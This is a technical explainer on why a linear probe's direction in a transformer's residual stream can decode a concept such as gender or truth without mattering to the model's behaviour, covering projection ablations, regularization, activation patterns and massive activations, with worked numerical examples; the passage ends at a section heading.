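# Why a linear probe's direction can carry a concept without affecting a model's behaviour

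## Activations, probes and projections

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict a concept, such as whether the person in a sentence is a "she" or a "he". Such probes are often almost perfectly accurate, and each one picks out a single direction in the space of activations. Yet deleting that direction while the network runs often changes its behaviour little. In *A Mystery About High Dimensional Concept Encoding*, Fabien Roger (2022) found this for gender in the language model GPT-2.

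### The residual stream

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The version Roger used has 48 layers, and its activations are 1,600 numbers long.

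The layers of a transformer add to the activation instead of replacing it. If hₗ is the activation that enters layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer computes, then the next layer receives

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

in the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in. Some components, the attention heads, copy information from one token's stream to another's. After "She took", that is how the activation at "took" can come to hold the gender of "She", which helps the network to favour "her" over "his" further on. Whatever a layer writes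 stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

The individual positions in the vector are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. So there is no particular reason to expect a single position, such as the 417th, to represent gender, and researchers look for directions instead.

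### Directions and variance

A direction is a unit vector v, a vector of length one. The dot product h·v gives an activation's coordinate along v, a single number, and any activation splits into a part along v and a remainder at right angles to it:

h = (h·v)v + remainder.

A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025.

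The spread of activations along v depends on the input texts. For a given dataset, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ. The variance along v is the average of ((h − μ)·v)², which equals v·Σv. If every sentence in the dataset starts with "She took" or "He took", gender may account for much of the spread along some directions. In ordinary web text, most tokens have nothing to do with a particular man or woman, so the spread along those directions will mostly have other causes.

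The first principal component is the direction v that maximizes the variance, v·Σv. The second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of Σ. They make convenient axes because the activations' coordinates along different components are uncorrelated over the dataset. The variance along any direction v is therefore an average of the components' variances, each weighted by the squared cosine between that component and v. Computing the components requires no labels, so someone can find them all for a set of sentences without knowing which sentences contain "she".

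### Training and scoring a probe

Labels are where the probe comes in. To build one for gender, a researcher writes many sentences with "she" and many with "he", runs them through the network, and stores the activation at a chosen layer and token. The network's own weights stay frozen. The probe then assigns each activation a probability of "she",

p(she) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training adjusts only the weight vector w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. For a concept with more than two values the probe has one weight vector per class, and for a numerical concept it is a linear regression. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use both kinds, and subtract the average activation first.

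The probe direction is w divided by its length. The probe's prediction depends only on the activation's coordinate along this direction. Two activations with the same coordinate get the same probability of "she", however much they differ in the other 1,599 dimensions.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training sentences, so researchers score it on different ones. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the standard procedure, which estimates the weights on one dataset and evaluates them on another. The gap between the two scores can be large. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted an ordinary regression probe to predict people's birth years from the 4,096-dimensional activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. Its mean squared error was 0.05 on the four-fifths of the data used for fitting and 0.38 on the remaining fifth, with birth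 years scaled to have a variance of 1.

Even a good held-out score needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that probes extract a significant amount of information from networks with random weights. A probe may also memorise which word goes with which label. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues train a second probe on a control task, in which each word type has a random label. They subtract the second probe's held-out score from the real probe's, and call the difference the real probe's selectivity.

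### Projecting out a direction

Deleting a direction means replacing each activation h, while the network runs, with

h′ = h − ((h − m)·v)v.

Here m is a reference activation that the researcher chooses. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives h′·v = m·v. Every activation now has the same coordinate along v, whether the sentence had "she" or "he" in it, and the remainder does not change.

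Setting m = 0 makes the coordinate zero. Jiang (2026) examines this version in *Refit the Probe*. Belrose and colleagues set m to the mean activation over a dataset. Roger used the median of the coordinates along v.

Suppose, for example, that the coordinate along v is about 12 in "she" sentences and about 10 in "he" sentences, with equally many of each. Setting it to zero moves every activation by 10 to 12 units, at least five times the gap between the two groups. Setting it to the mean, 11, moves each by about one unit. Both edits remove the difference between "she" and "he" along v, but zeroing may also break something else. Belrose and colleagues warn that later computations may rely on a coordinate being large and positive everywhere, as a kind of built-in constant, even though it carries no useful information about the input. Zeroing it would then do damage that looks like the loss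 of a concept.

The two edits differ only by a vector that is the same for every sentence. A new probe can absorb that vector into its constant b, so the choice of m doesn't affect whether gender can still be decoded after the edit. The choice can still change the model's output, but only through the shift by that vector.

The mean depends on the dataset used to compute it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a component with its mean deletes what varies across the chosen distribution and preserves what is constant across it. If nine sentences in ten had "he", the mean in the example would be 10.2, and projection would push all the sentences towards "he" instead of making them neutral. The median would be worse, since it would fall among the "he" sentences. On a balanced dataset the median is a reasonable choice, and a few extreme activations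 affect it less than they affect the mean.

I would not conclude that the mean is always gentler than zero.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero in convolutional image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, perhaps because units in such networks are often already at zero.

Where the edit happens also matters. Jiang insists that the probe and the projection must act on the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. In one common software implementation, the last entry in the list of stored activations has already gone through a final rescaling step, so a probe fitted there and a projection applied to the residual stream act on different vectors. Later layers can also write the component back after a projection at one layer, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes its direction at all 80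 layers of the model it studies.

### Four claims about a concept and a direction

Someone who announces a "gender direction" v could mean any of these:

- Gender is decodable: a probe can predict "she" or "he" from the activations.
- Gender lies along v: the activations differ by gender in their coordinate along v and nowhere else.
- The model needs v: without the differences along v, it no longer gets pronouns right (necessity).
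- Changing v is enough: altering the coordinate along v turns "her" into "his" in the output (sufficiency).

A held-out probe score, compared with a control, is evidence only about whether a property can be decoded from the activations. Belinkov attributes this limit to the fact that the model and the probe are trained separately, so the probe's score depends on the activations but not on what the model then does with them. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, likewise distinguishes carrying information about a property from using it. Her example is a model that reads "The doctor told the patient he was unwell" and takes the unwell person to be the doctor, but picks the patient when the pronoun is "she". One possible explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. A probe that decodes "male" from the activation at "doctor" would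 not establish this explanation, because the model's answer might not depend on that information.

To check whether gender lies only along v, the researcher projects out v and trains a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still distinguishes "she" from "he", gender was also present in other directions.

To test whether the direction v is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher projects it out while the model runs and compares the effect on the output with that of projecting out a random direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study survived. Changed wording alone is therefore poor evidence that a direction matters. A direction may also be necessary for the behaviour on only some inputs. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026),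 projecting out a probe direction at one layer flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements.

A model may work without the direction v and still depend on gender, if it can get gender from the rest of the activation. Jiang argues that projecting out one direction cannot show whether the model needs the concept, and that such a test has to remove everything a linear probe can find, as amnesic probing does.

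A test of sufficiency has to change the coordinate instead of flattening it. Roger's test, in a follow-up post, uses pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". He runs the "his" sentence, replaces its coordinate along v with the one from the "her" sentence, and checks whether the model now predicts what it would have predicted for "her". The output has to change in the way expected from the change in the concept, which is also how Emneby and colleagues define a faithful intervention. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that setting a whole set of gender-associated directions to the average values of the opposite gender, and amplifying them, reversed almost all of the model's "he" and "she" predictions. This supports sufficiency for the set at that strength, but not for any single direction in it.

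A direction can be sufficient to change a model's behaviour without being necessary for it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested a direction that separates English from Chinese in a Qwen language model. Adding a multiple of it at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, against 0.027 for a random vector of the same length. In tests of switching from Chinese to English, projecting the direction out in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese close to its baseline of 0.890, while projecting it out at layer 24 cut the share to 0.176. The paper attributes this drop to the model falling back on English, and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary.

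Roger acknowledges that a successful swap doesn't show that v is specific to gender, because the swap would also succeed if v carried much other information as well. He therefore tries the same direction on unrelated concepts, where a direction specific to gender should have little effect.

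## How a linear probe chooses its direction

Training adjusts a probe's weights only to predict the label. But someone who wants to edit the network usually needs to know how the activation moves when the concept changes, say from "he" to "she". If μ₀ is the average activation in "he" sentences and μ₁ the average in "she" sentences, the obvious estimate of that movement is μ₁ − μ₀, and the unit vector along it is the mean-difference direction. A probe can predict gender almost perfectly even when its direction is nearly at right angles to the mean-difference direction.

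### The weights for two classes

Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. In this section Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations spread around the mean of their own class instead of the overall mean. The log-density of class k at an activation h is

−½(h − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μₖ) + constant,

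with the same constant for both classes. When you subtract the "he" version from the "she" version, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, which leaves

log [p(h | she) / p(h | he)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant.

A logistic probe models the log-odds of "she" as w·h + b. With enough data, training therefore arrives at

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

These are the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that ordinary least-squares regression on the class labels gives the same direction.

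The formula is useful even when the activations are not Gaussian. Among all weight vectors, this one maximizes

w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(w·Σw),

which is the gap between the class means along w, measured in within-class standard deviations. It also makes no difference to the direction whether you use the within-class covariance or the total covariance. The total covariance only adds a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ, and this changes the length of the solution but not where it points.

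If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, the weight on coordinate i is simply

wᵢ = gapᵢ / σᵢ²,

where gapᵢ is the difference between the class means and σᵢ is the within-class standard deviation. The two divisions by σᵢ do different jobs. The first turns the gap into a number of standard deviations, which is how well the coordinate distinguishes the classes. The second compensates for the coordinate's scale, because a coordinate that barely varies needs a large weight to have any influence on the prediction. A quiet coordinate with a clean gap benefits from both.

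### A loud coordinate and a quiet one

A simple example has just two coordinates, which could be any two perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, and there are equally many "she" and "he" sentences.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class means | 6 | 0.6 |
| Within-class standard deviation | 3 | 0.1 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 2 | 6 |
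| Probe weight, gap/σ² | 0.67 | 60 |
| Share of total variance | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The shares of variance include the spread between the classes as well as the spread within them, so the total variance is 9 + 3² = 18 for coordinate 1 and 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10 for coordinate 2.

The probe's weights are (0.67, 60), so its direction is only 0.6° from the coordinate 2 axis. The class means are 6.3 standard deviations apart along this direction. A threshold halfway between them is 3.2 standard deviations from each mean, so the probe is about 99.9% accurate.

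The mean difference is (6, 0.6), which points 5.7° from coordinate 1 and about 84° from the probe direction. The class means are only 2.0 standard deviations apart along this direction, so using it as a classifier gives about 84% accuracy.

Neither direction is a mistake. Coordinate 2 does differ between the classes, and a larger sample would not change the result. But when "he" becomes "she", the activation moves ten times as far along coordinate 1 as along coordinate 2. Someone who looked only at the probe's weights would think it moves farther along coordinate 2.

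In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) study how LLaMA-2 language models represent whether a statement is true. They use the mean difference as the truth direction, but multiply it by Σ⁻¹ when classifying new statements from the same distribution as the training data.

### Sampling noise and regularization

Coordinate 2 in the example carries the concept, but a probe can also put large weights on quiet directions that carry nothing. Emneby and colleagues' theory explains how this happens.

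They analyse linear regressions, such as the birth-year probe in the previous section, in the basis of principal components. Let z be an activation's coordinate on one component and f the target, with both centred on zero, and let there be n examples. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate problem for each one: find the w that minimizes

Σⱼ (w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

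The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the sample covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the variance along the component.

A component unrelated to birth year has zero true covariance with the target, but in a sample of n people chance alone produces a covariance of about σ·σ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Least squares divides this covariance by σ², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n). This weight grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

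For example, if n is 8,000 and σ_f is 1, a component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year has a covariance of 1 and gets a weight of 0.25. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a chance covariance of about 0.0001 and gets a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as large. With λ/n = 1, the two weights become 0.2 and 0.0001, so the irrelevant component barely affects the probe's direction.

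The irrelevant component still has little effect on the prediction. Its contribution, w·z, typically has size σ_f/√n, or about 1% of the target's standard deviation, no matter how small σ is. So a single low-variance component can dominate the direction without noticeably lowering the probe's score.

Thousands of them do add up. With 4,096 components and 6,400 training examples, the textbook formula for least squares predicts a held-out error about 7.7 times the training error, which is close to the ratio for the birth-year probe.

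A held-out test catches only covariance that doesn't recur in new data. Emneby and colleagues point out that a low-variance component may have a small covariance with the target that recurs in every sample, even though the network never uses that component. Least squares inflates this covariance in the same way. They enumerated every input sequence for a small transformer, which eliminated sampling noise, and the least-squares probe still put most of its weight on a component with almost no variance.

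### What a very strong penalty does

As λ grows, σ² matters less and less in the denominator, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For two classes, the covariance between the activation and the label is

π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where π is the share of "she" sentences. This is the mean difference multiplied by a constant, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, also prove. A very strong penalty therefore turns the probe direction into the mean-difference direction.

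In the two-coordinate example, ridge regression gives weights proportional to 6/(9 + λ/n) and 0.6/(0.01 + λ/n), with these results:

| λ/n | Angle from coordinate 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6° | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.9° | 96.1% |
| 1 | 45.3° | 86.4% |
| 10 | 79.2° | 84.6% |
| Very large | 84.3° | 84.4% |

Anyone who picks λ by accuracy will pick the smallest one here.

A strong penalty moves the probe's direction toward the difference between the class means, which need not be the direction of greatest variance. A component that varies widely with sentence length but not with gender has zero covariance with the label and gets zero weight at every λ. In the example, the mean difference lies close to coordinate 1, the high-variance coordinate, only because the class gap is also larger there. If coordinate 1 had no gap, it would still hold about 99% of the variance within the classes,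 but the mean difference would lie exactly along coordinate 2.

Emneby and colleagues note that the theory gives a reason to distrust the direction of an unpenalized probe, but does not show that a penalized probe finds the direction the network uses, or that the directions networks use have high variance.

The theory also covers only regression on a continuous target, whereas most probes are logistic. Pahde and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic probes, assuming Gaussian noise. They compare two weight vectors that give the same average output for each class, but one vector's outputs vary more around that average. The log-likelihood is a concave function of the output, so shifting an output towards the wrong class lowers it more than an equal shift towards the right class raises it. More variation therefore lowers the expected log-likelihood, and training favours the weight vector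 whose outputs vary less.

### Weights and patterns

Even with unlimited data, a probe can also give a large weight to a coordinate where the classes do not differ, if that coordinate helps cancel noise in another one.

Haufe and colleagues explain this for brain recordings, where researchers had long read a classifier's weights as a map of which electrodes pick up a mental process. In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, with weights of (1, −1), so channel 2 gets an equally large weight although it contains no signal. In a language model, channel 1 could be a direction that varies with both gender and sentence length, and channel 2 a direction that varies with length alone.

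Their second example has numbers. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 does not distinguish the classes. The within-class covariance matrix is

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15],

in which the off-diagonal entries show that the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The formula Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the other. It earns that weight: the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

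To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues compute what they call an activation pattern, as opposed to the weights, which they call a filter. The pattern is the covariance of each channel with the probe's output, w·h. Up to a constant factor, this is

pattern = Σw.

For weights of (1, 2), the first entry of Σw is 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 and the second is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0. The pattern therefore correctly points along channel 1 alone.

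In the example with the loud and the quiet coordinate, Σw is (9 × 0.67, 0.01 × 60), or (6, 0.6), which is the mean difference again. This follows from w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), because multiplying by Σ undoes the inverse. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that for an ordinary least-squares probe the pattern adds no information beyond the class averages. The weights and the pattern point the same way only if Σw is a multiple of w, for instance when the activations vary equally in every direction.

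The conversion works less well for a heavily penalized probe. Its weights already point close to the mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, so multiplying them by Σ gives roughly the direction of Σ(μ₁ − μ₀), which is tilted towards the directions in which the activations vary most.

A simulation in the same work measured this discrepancy on 100 datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 samples. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise the rest. The weights of logistic classifiers had a correlation with the true signal pattern of 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty, while the patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. Across datasets, all the classifiers consistently put large weights on a corner of the channel grid where only the distractor was present.

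Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularization does not make weights interpretable, which is compatible with the ridge theory. The penalty moved the weights towards the true pattern, but the researchers chose its strength by cross-validated prediction, which gives no reason to keep increasing the penalty until the weights match the pattern.

Pahde and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. They trained image classifiers on photographs of skin lesions, some of which had an artificial timestamp. Because they could add the timestamp to any image, they knew how it moved the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, they compared this true direction with the weights of a linear classifier and with the mean difference. They did the same with an artificial brightness change in hand X-rays and with the parts of computer-generated birds. In every layer and dataset, the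 mean difference was closer to the true direction, while the linear classifier's weights separated the images better. Later work such as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adopts the pattern as its definition of a concept's direction.

The mean difference contains everything that differs between the two sets of sentences. If the "she" sentences mention nurses more often, the mean difference will point partly towards nurses. Matched sentences that differ only in the pronoun avoid much of this problem. Using the pattern does not solve it, since neither the pattern nor the probe's weights can separate two signals that always occur together.

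Irrelevant channels do not always get large weights. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argue that Haufe and colleagues' examples have unusually weak signals. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added artificial signals of varying strength to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain, and trained classifiers to detect them. Channels without an added signal rarely ranked among the ten with the largest weights, especially when the signal was strong and present in many channels.

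That is good evidence that weights are sometimes a fair guide. It is less informative about low-variance directions, because the researchers had rescaled every channel by its baseline variation before training. Activations in a residual stream can vary much more in some directions than in others, and probes are usually trained on them without rescaling.

### Points near the boundary

The formulas so far depend only on means and covariances, which are calculated from all the activations. The directions found by logistic probes and support vector machines also depend on which activations lie near the boundary between the classes.

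For a logistic probe with a ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the weights at the end of training satisfy

λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for "she" and 0 for "he", and pᵢ is the probability of "she" that the probe assigns to sentence i. Each activation therefore contributes in proportion to the probe's error on it.

If the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero and the probe gives every sentence nearly the same probability. All the activations in a class then count equally, and the sum is a multiple of the mean difference, as in ridge regression. If the penalty is weak and the classes are well separated, the probe gives most sentences a probability close to their true label, 0 or 1. The errors on those sentences are close to zero, so the few sentences near the boundary determine the direction.

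Marks and Tegmark describe the extreme case, in which a hyperplane can separate the classes perfectly and there is no penalty. Logistic regression then converges to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest activations. A support vector machine finds the same direction. Perfect separation is common in practice, because a probe with more dimensions than training sentences can almost always achieve it. With 1,600 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, it could do so even for random labels.

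*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) illustrates that when the classes are separable, a support vector machine's direction depends only on each class's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all of its points. Moving most of the interior points to one end of the hull would leave this direction unchanged, but it would change the mean difference, which takes every point into account. The drawback of using the mean difference is that a few extreme outliers can pull a class's mean away from where most of its points are.

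The maximum-margin direction can still rely on a quiet coordinate. In a sample of a hundred sentences from the two-coordinate example, the classes overlap heavily along coordinate 1, but coordinate 2 usually separates them completely. So a support vector machine has to rely mostly on coordinate 2 to get any margin.

How far a probe's direction diverges from the mean difference has to be measured in each language model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between them across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen, or about 8° and 11°. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, or about 37°.

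The paper attributes the Qwen result to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations, which makes the logistic probe rotate away from the mean difference to classify more of them correctly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise expects a logistic probe to have an advantage when the class means are not the best guide to separating the classes. So an angle of 84° is possible, but not every probe produces it. The angle also depends on the penalty, since a strong one keeps the two directions close together whatever the data look like.

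### Standardized features

Researchers often standardize activations before they fit a probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation σ over the dataset, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1. The probe then has weights w_z that apply to the standardized activations z. To get a direction in the residual stream, they have to map the weights back:

w = w_z / σ,

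with a separate division for each coordinate.

Dividing by the standard deviations σ correctly converts the probe's weights w_z on the standardized activations z into weights on the raw activations h, because w_z·z equals (w_z/σ)·h plus a constant. Jiang warns that projecting w_z itself out of the raw activations would remove a different direction from the one the probe used. However, the division also increases the relative weight of coordinates that hardly vary. If two coordinates have the same standardized weight but standard deviations of 4 and 0.02, the second ends up with 200 times the weight of the first.

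Standardizing doesn't change the final direction of a probe trained without a penalty. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying a coordinate by γ divides its logistic weight by γ, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The mean difference in that coordinate is instead multiplied by γ.

With a penalty, standardizing does matter. On raw activations, the penalty falls hardest on low-variance coordinates, because they need large weights to have any influence. Standardizing removes this disadvantage. In the two-coordinate example, a strong enough ridge penalty on the raw activations turns the probe 84° away from coordinate 2. If you standardize first and then map the weights back, the probe stays within about 3° of coordinate 2, however strong the penalty. A researcher who standardizes could therefore regularize heavily and still get a direction along which the activations have almost no variance.

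Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the mapped-back probe direction with the variance along random unit vectors at the same layer. For most of the models and tasks, the variance along the probe direction was tens of times that along a random one. The exception was Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, on the task of tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. The ratio of the two variances averaged 1.0 in that case and never exceeded 2.4, although the probe was about 98% accurate. Jiang does not interpret the effect of deleting a single direction when this ratio is below three.

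## Where activations vary most

A direction can be "large" in three senses, and each can pick out a different vector, so the directions along which activations vary most may not be the ones that matter most to the network.

### Three meanings of "large"

The first principal component maximizes the total variance around the overall mean. The mean-difference direction maximizes the gap between the class means, and an unpenalized probe maximizes that gap relative to the spread within each class.

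The example with a loud and a quiet coordinate needs one addition to separate all three. Suppose a third coordinate tracks sentence length. It has a standard deviation of 20, no gap between "she" and "he" sentences, and no correlation with the other two.

| | First principal component | Mean-difference direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 400 | 18 | 0.12 |
| Gap between class means | 0 | 6.0 | 0.67 |
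| Gap in within-class standard deviations | 0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The first principal component is now the sentence-length coordinate, which accounts for 96% of the total variance and carries no information about gender. The probe direction accounts for 0.03% of the variance. The first principal component is at right angles to the other two directions, which are still 84° apart.

With equally many sentences in each class, the quantities are related by

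total variance along v = within-class variance along v + gap²/4.

A large gap always produces some variance, but variance can also be large when the gap is small. Gender accounts for 91% of the variance along the probe direction, but the total variance along that direction is small.

Confusing these meanings can mislead someone choosing a layer to probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes earlier work that picked the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance, taken over all coordinates at once. In the example, this ratio is about 0.02 because differences in sentence length make the within-class variance so large, yet a probe is 99.9% accurate.

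### Massive activations

In real transformers, one direction often dominates the total variance as much as sentence length does in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. At layers 3 to 5, the first principal component held about 93% of the variance. In three untrained copies with random weights, it held about 4% on the same text, so training produces the dominant direction.

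The share was 5% in the trained model's embeddings, before the first layer. It reached 59% at layer 2, stayed above 87% from layer 3 to layer 8, and was 6% after the final normalization. In the middle layers of other models, it was 97% for the 12-layer version of GPT-2, 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, 99.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% for Gemma-2-9B.

The largest variance comes from massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. In GPT-2 they occur in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, which are examples of outlier dimensions. Trained models evidently favour particular coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would spread the huge values over all the coordinates, but the variance along their common direction would stay the same.

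A few tokens are enough to dominate the variance. If a share p of tokens have the value M in some coordinate, and the rest have values near zero, its variance is about

p(1 − p)M².

Delisle and Tan found unusually long activation vectors at 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens. If these vectors extend 3,000 units further along one direction than the other tokens' vectors do, a realistic distance, the variance along that direction is about 124,000. Even if all the other directions had a combined variance of 4,000, this direction would account for 97% of the total.

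Researchers had seen parts of this before. According to Delisle and Tan, Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between word representations. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations can be mostly independent of the input, and that they attract attention to the tokens where they occur. Such a token is called an attention sink because many attention heads put most of their weight on it, whatever the text is about.

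*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that early layers write the values into the residual stream, where they persist until late layers add nearly equal and opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that after one particular layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. Removing attention sinks completely made the models worse, but weakening them moderately helped.

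*Transient Reserves* also tested the connection between the values and the sinks. In one test, holding the three massive coordinates at fixed values throughout the network cut attention on the first token from 0.675 to 0.049. The paper concludes that the causal link depends on the architecture.

### The choice of tokens

The largest values often occur at the first token, so the first principal component depends heavily on which tokens the dataset includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text and recomputed the components, its share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M and hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, so those two models must have massive activations at later tokens too.

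The first component's share of the variance also depends on the length of the texts. In another test on Pythia-160M, the share was 88% with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512, and 33% with 2,049. A statement such as "the first component holds 93% of the variance" therefore describes a particular model on a particular set of texts. A researcher who stores activations only from the last token of each sentence, as is common in probing, may never see the direction along which activations vary most across all tokens.

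### What the largest component carries

Delisle and Tan trained probes on four text-classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories. They averaged each text's activations over up to 64 tokens. In GPT-2, the mean accuracy was 80.0% both with the full activations and after they removed the first component. The component alone gave 38%, which is little better than guessing. Across eight models, removing it never changed the mean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

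The direction with nearly all the variance was therefore almost useless for finding these concepts, but the models' predictions depended on it. Delisle and Tan replaced the coordinate along it with its overall mean while the network ran, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The table converts their results to perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

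| Model | Unedited | First component at its overall mean | First component at the mean for each position | Second component removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 | 68 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 100 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 4,640 | 84 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, using a separate mean for each token position repaired almost all of the damage. The coordinate has to be huge at the first token for these models to work properly, but it does not have to vary from one text to another. Qwen is different, presumably because a token's position does not determine whether it has a massive activation there.

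A high-ranking component is not always important. Removing the second component hurt GPT-2's predictions, made no difference to Qwen's and slightly improved Gemma's.

### The variance along truth directions

The share of activation variance along a probe's direction can range from tiny to the largest of any direction. Poulis and colleagues trained logistic probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activation at the final token. For layer 25, they report the share of variance along each probe's direction and along the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it.

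| Statements | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact ("The city of Paris is in France") | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
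| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

In seven of the nine tasks, some perpendicular direction had more variance than the truth direction. The exceptions were negated facts and joined facts, where no perpendicular direction had as much variance, so the first principal component must lie within 45° of the truth direction. Someone who computed the components without labels could have come close to finding the truth direction in those two datasets.

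Even the smallest shares are larger than average. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so the average direction accounts for 0.024% of the variance, and a share of 0.5% is about 20 times that.

The column does not measure how well the model represents truth. The probes for counting over two cities were almost perfect, and the truth direction there accounted for 3.3% of the variance. With three arithmetic operations, true and false statements were thoroughly mixed even along the truth direction, so the 0.5% there is the variance along a direction that barely separates them.

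Half the statements in each task are true and most of the wording is fixed, so truth accounts for an unusually large part of the differences between activations. I expect the probe directions to account for a smaller share of the variance on ordinary text. The probes also had a weight penalty, and without it the activations might have varied less along their directions.

### Keeping only the top components

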